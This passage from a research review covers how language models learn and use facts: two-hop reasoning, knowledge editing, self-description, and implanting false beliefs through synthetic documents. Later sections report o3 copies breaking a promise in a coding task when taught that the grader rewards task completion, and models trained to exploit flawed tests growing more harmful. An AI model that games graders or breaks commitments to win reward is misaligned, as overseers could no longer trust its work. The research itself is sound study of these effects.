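2. "Hay" is now part of the text, so the model reads it and writes "Showing".

Without a chain of thought, the model has to write "Showing" immediately. Early layers must get from Russ to Hay, and later layers from Hay to the city, although the name "Hay" never appears in the text.

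The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and answered the two-hop questions well with a chain of thought. Without one, they scored no better than chance, even though the training data included two-hop questions and answers for 450 couples. The test used 243 other couples.

The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. A model can use Hay to find the city only if it stores the marriage in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If facts were stored at random, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training early layers on the marriages and later layers on the birthplaces, but this didn't help.

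They suspect instead that the model learns the two facts in mismatched formats. Learning about the marriage gives it an internal state suited to *writing* "Hay", while learning about the birthplace teaches it what to do after *reading* "Hay". To answer at once, the model would have to use the state for writing "Hay" as if it had just read the name.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on meaningless symbols. The model was trained on every fact on its own, and on some facts also as parts of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. It eventually answered new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed, however long the training lasted.

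When the model failed, its lower layers still computed the middle term. Its upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output, and had not been trained to use a middle term to find something else. When the researchers trained those layers to start from internal states instead of words, the model did substantially better on the questions it had failed.

This may explain why Balesni and colleagues had more success when they combined invented facts with real ones. For example, they taught a model that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. When the model answered immediately, it was right about 20% of the time. It could recall only about 65% of the real facts, so it combined the two facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could have. The real fact is the second step in these questions,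 and the model had probably used many such facts that way during its original training.

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the information is merely in the wrong place. They taught six small models biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions. The researchers then copied a model's own activations for the first term from one layer to another while it worked on the same question. This added no information but raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on the biomedical questions from 12.4% to 50.4%.

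The gain overstates what a model could do unaided, because the researchers used the right answers to pick the layers that worked best. They then fixed one pair of layers for each model and trained the earlier layer to carry the information that the later one carried. This training nearly doubled Qwen 2.5's two-hop accuracy with no editing at test time. These results are better evidence than the probe studies that a path from knowledge to output is missing, because moving the information changed the answers.

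Recent large models can answer many two-hop questions about real facts without writing out their reasoning. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4, an older model, got 31% and 7%. The total failure with invented facts is therefore not a fixed limit on language models.

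The gap hasn't closed. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large open models with their written reasoning switched off. On questions that required combining two facts they knew, the models scored between 37% and 64%. In another test, the prompt supplied the facts, using invented names and mixing them with 16 irrelevant chains of facts. The models then scored at least 94%, even when they had to combine three facts. They can combine facts in a single pass, but do it much less reliably when they also have to retrieve them from their weights.

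Training can also undo this ability without harming recall. In Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), small models trained to predict only the answers learned almost perfectly to answer questions that require combining two facts (two-hop questions). With ordinary training on every word, their accuracy rose and then fell, although they could still recall both facts.

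### Edits that leave related facts unchanged

Researchers can also overwrite a single fact by changing selected weights instead of training the model on sentences. If they edit a footballer's club from one in Paris to one in Madrid, the model's answers about his home stadium and league should change too, but its answer about his birthplace should not. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) called these further changes ripple effects and introduced a test for them. The leading editing methods of the time often changed the target fact without changing the facts that depend on it.

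A model may fail to act on a new fact partly because the old one is still stored in it. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), two common editing methods suppress the original fact rather than erase it. Blocking a small part of the edited model brought back original facts, including ones the researchers hadn't used to find that part.

Some newer methods do better. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores updated facts in a separate memory that the model consults as it reads. When models reasoned in a chain of thought, they used these facts to answer questions of up to four steps, because each written step could call up the next fact. The same study found that editing methods with similar success on the edited sentence differed widely when the question was reworded. Success on the edited sentence is therefore poor evidence that a model will reliably state the fact, let alone use it.

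### Lessons that reach behaviour unprompted

Some of what models learn in training does affect later answers without any reminder. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant information is in the training data, not the prompt. For example, each training document might give the distance between an unnamed city and one known city, so that only the distances together identify the unnamed city as Paris. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on five tasks in which the data implied a fact without stating it. The models could state the fact and use it in new kinds of question without a chain of thought. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the training examples in the prompt did not.

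Models can also describe tendencies they learned only from examples. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions. When asked how they chose between lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff trained GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful and then on data that reverses the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first training than after the second.

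This is the progression Karmiloff-Smith described in children, who can carry out a procedure before they can state it, although a simpler process may explain the models' self-descriptions. Training on risky choices could strengthen a general association with risk, which would then affect both the choices and the self-description. Self-descriptions can also be accurate without reflecting anything specific to the model. In one test in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), training a model to predict its own behaviour made its self-reports more accurate. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of what the model would do, because the training had made it more typical.

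Training sometimes makes a model better at using a fact but worse at reporting it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to avoid five ingredients. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but the average number of constraints it listed when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of five. The likely cause of this double dissociation is that a model that has learned not to write an ingredient's name also leaves it out of a list of things to avoid. Its knowledge of the same ingredients, tested with questions about other people, also fell from 93% to 36%.

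### Testing how deeply a model holds a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, carried out the most thorough study of whether taught facts behave like ordinary knowledge. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, by three methods:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Editing: a program changed selected weights to overwrite each part of the fact.
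- Synthetic documents: Claude models wrote a large collection of news articles, textbook passages and other texts set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 40,000 of them, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test whether the model used this fact, the researchers gave it tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and synthetic documents usually produced answers that fitted the false fact, while editing mostly failed to.

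The two successful methods, prompting and training on documents, gave different results when the researchers challenged the fact. They told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the fact, while the model trained on documents usually defended it, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. More reasoning didn't change this. In a test on Qwen3-32B, the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

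The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. The model had what Schwitzgebel calls an in-between belief, and a single test would have been misleading.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted ones. The probe usually classified the false facts as true, whether they came from documents or from a prompt. Since the prompted model readily abandoned those facts, this probe can't distinguish a lasting belief from compliance with a prompt.

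A stricter probe looked for *any* direction that separated implanted false facts from true ones, including implanted true ones. This test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 20 false facts. The table shows the results for facts taught by documents.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe tell it was false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in 2025 | Never |
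| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | For 2 of 5 facts |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probe detected the taught facts, but that doesn't prove the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

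The tests of use have a weakness too. Claude wrote the documents from a description that included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have read about bakery safety at 450 °F in training. An answer that seems to require several steps of inference could therefore be partly recall.

### Newer tests of implanted beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to teach OpenAI models a fact. At first, the models reliably stated the fact when asked but often didn't use it in tasks. The method of Slocum and colleagues puts a fixed marker before each document and adds web pages, both to keep a model from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations. When Højmark and colleagues left out both steps, the models recalled the fact more readily, though still rarely in some tasks.

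They then taught opposite facts to two copies of a late training version of o3. One copy learned that the grader, the program that scores a model's work in training, rewards finishing a task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. In a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise, the first copy broke it 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier version of o3, the figures were 40% and 24%.

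The late version clearly used what it had learned. Its behaviour also suggests that some of the shortcuts METR saw in o3 were attempts to get a high score, because a fixed habit of finishing tasks wouldn't depend on what the grader rewards. The weaker effect in the earlier version is harder to interpret, because the fact may have influenced its choices less, or that version may have been less inclined to do what the grader rewards.

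*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether a belief affects what a model learns from later training, which earlier tests had missed. Models that learn to exploit flaws in scoring often become harmful in other ways too. Telling a model in its training prompts that such exploits are acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents with that message. The model then endorsed the message when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. But when they trained it to exploit flawed coding tests, it became more harmful than a model that had never read the documents.

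Documents that linked such exploits to particular ethical views did shape what the model learned later, when no strong association existed before. A model may therefore express a new belief correctly in every conversational test, yet an older association may still override that belief when further training draws on both. The message was about what is acceptable, so the result may not apply to plain facts such as the baking temperature of cakes.

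### What carries a fact from recall to use

Varied wording helps a model recognise a new question about the same fact, but even 30 wordings weren't enough for models to reverse a fact in Berglund and colleagues' experiments or combine two facts in Balesni and colleagues'. Varied contexts help more. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved performance on tests of indirect use. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) similarly found that models were better at using new knowledge to answer other questions when they learned it from background stories than from isolated facts.

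More varied documents also cover more of the fact's consequences, so these results don't show whether variety helps a model infer consequences or just gives it more of them to learn. For a developer who wants a fact to affect behaviour, the difference matters only in situations that no document describes.

Training a model on examples that use some facts can help it use other facts, but only for some kinds of use. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models memorised pairs of names linked by a meaningless symbol. After training on ordinary questions about a small subset of the pairs, they could answer such questions about the rest. In the study by Balesni and colleagues, by contrast, 450 solved examples didn't enable models to combine facts about other couples. The results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the second fact in a combination must itself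 have served as a second step during training.

Training can also teach a model the general skill of using facts from its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact stated before each document. They then put new false facts in the same position and measured how often the model's answers acted on the fact without citing the prompt. The share rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. Some of this increase is a change in how the model presented its answers, because the original model often went along with a fact but said where it came from. When challenged, the trained model also gave up the facts more easily than models that had learned a single fact from documents.

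When a model has to combine facts or convert one into another form, writing out its reasoning is the most reliable way to help it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, this worked only when written reasoning was used in both training and testing. It didn't help with reversed questions, where success stayed near zero whatever the prompt, because the model couldn't retrieve the name it needed to write down.
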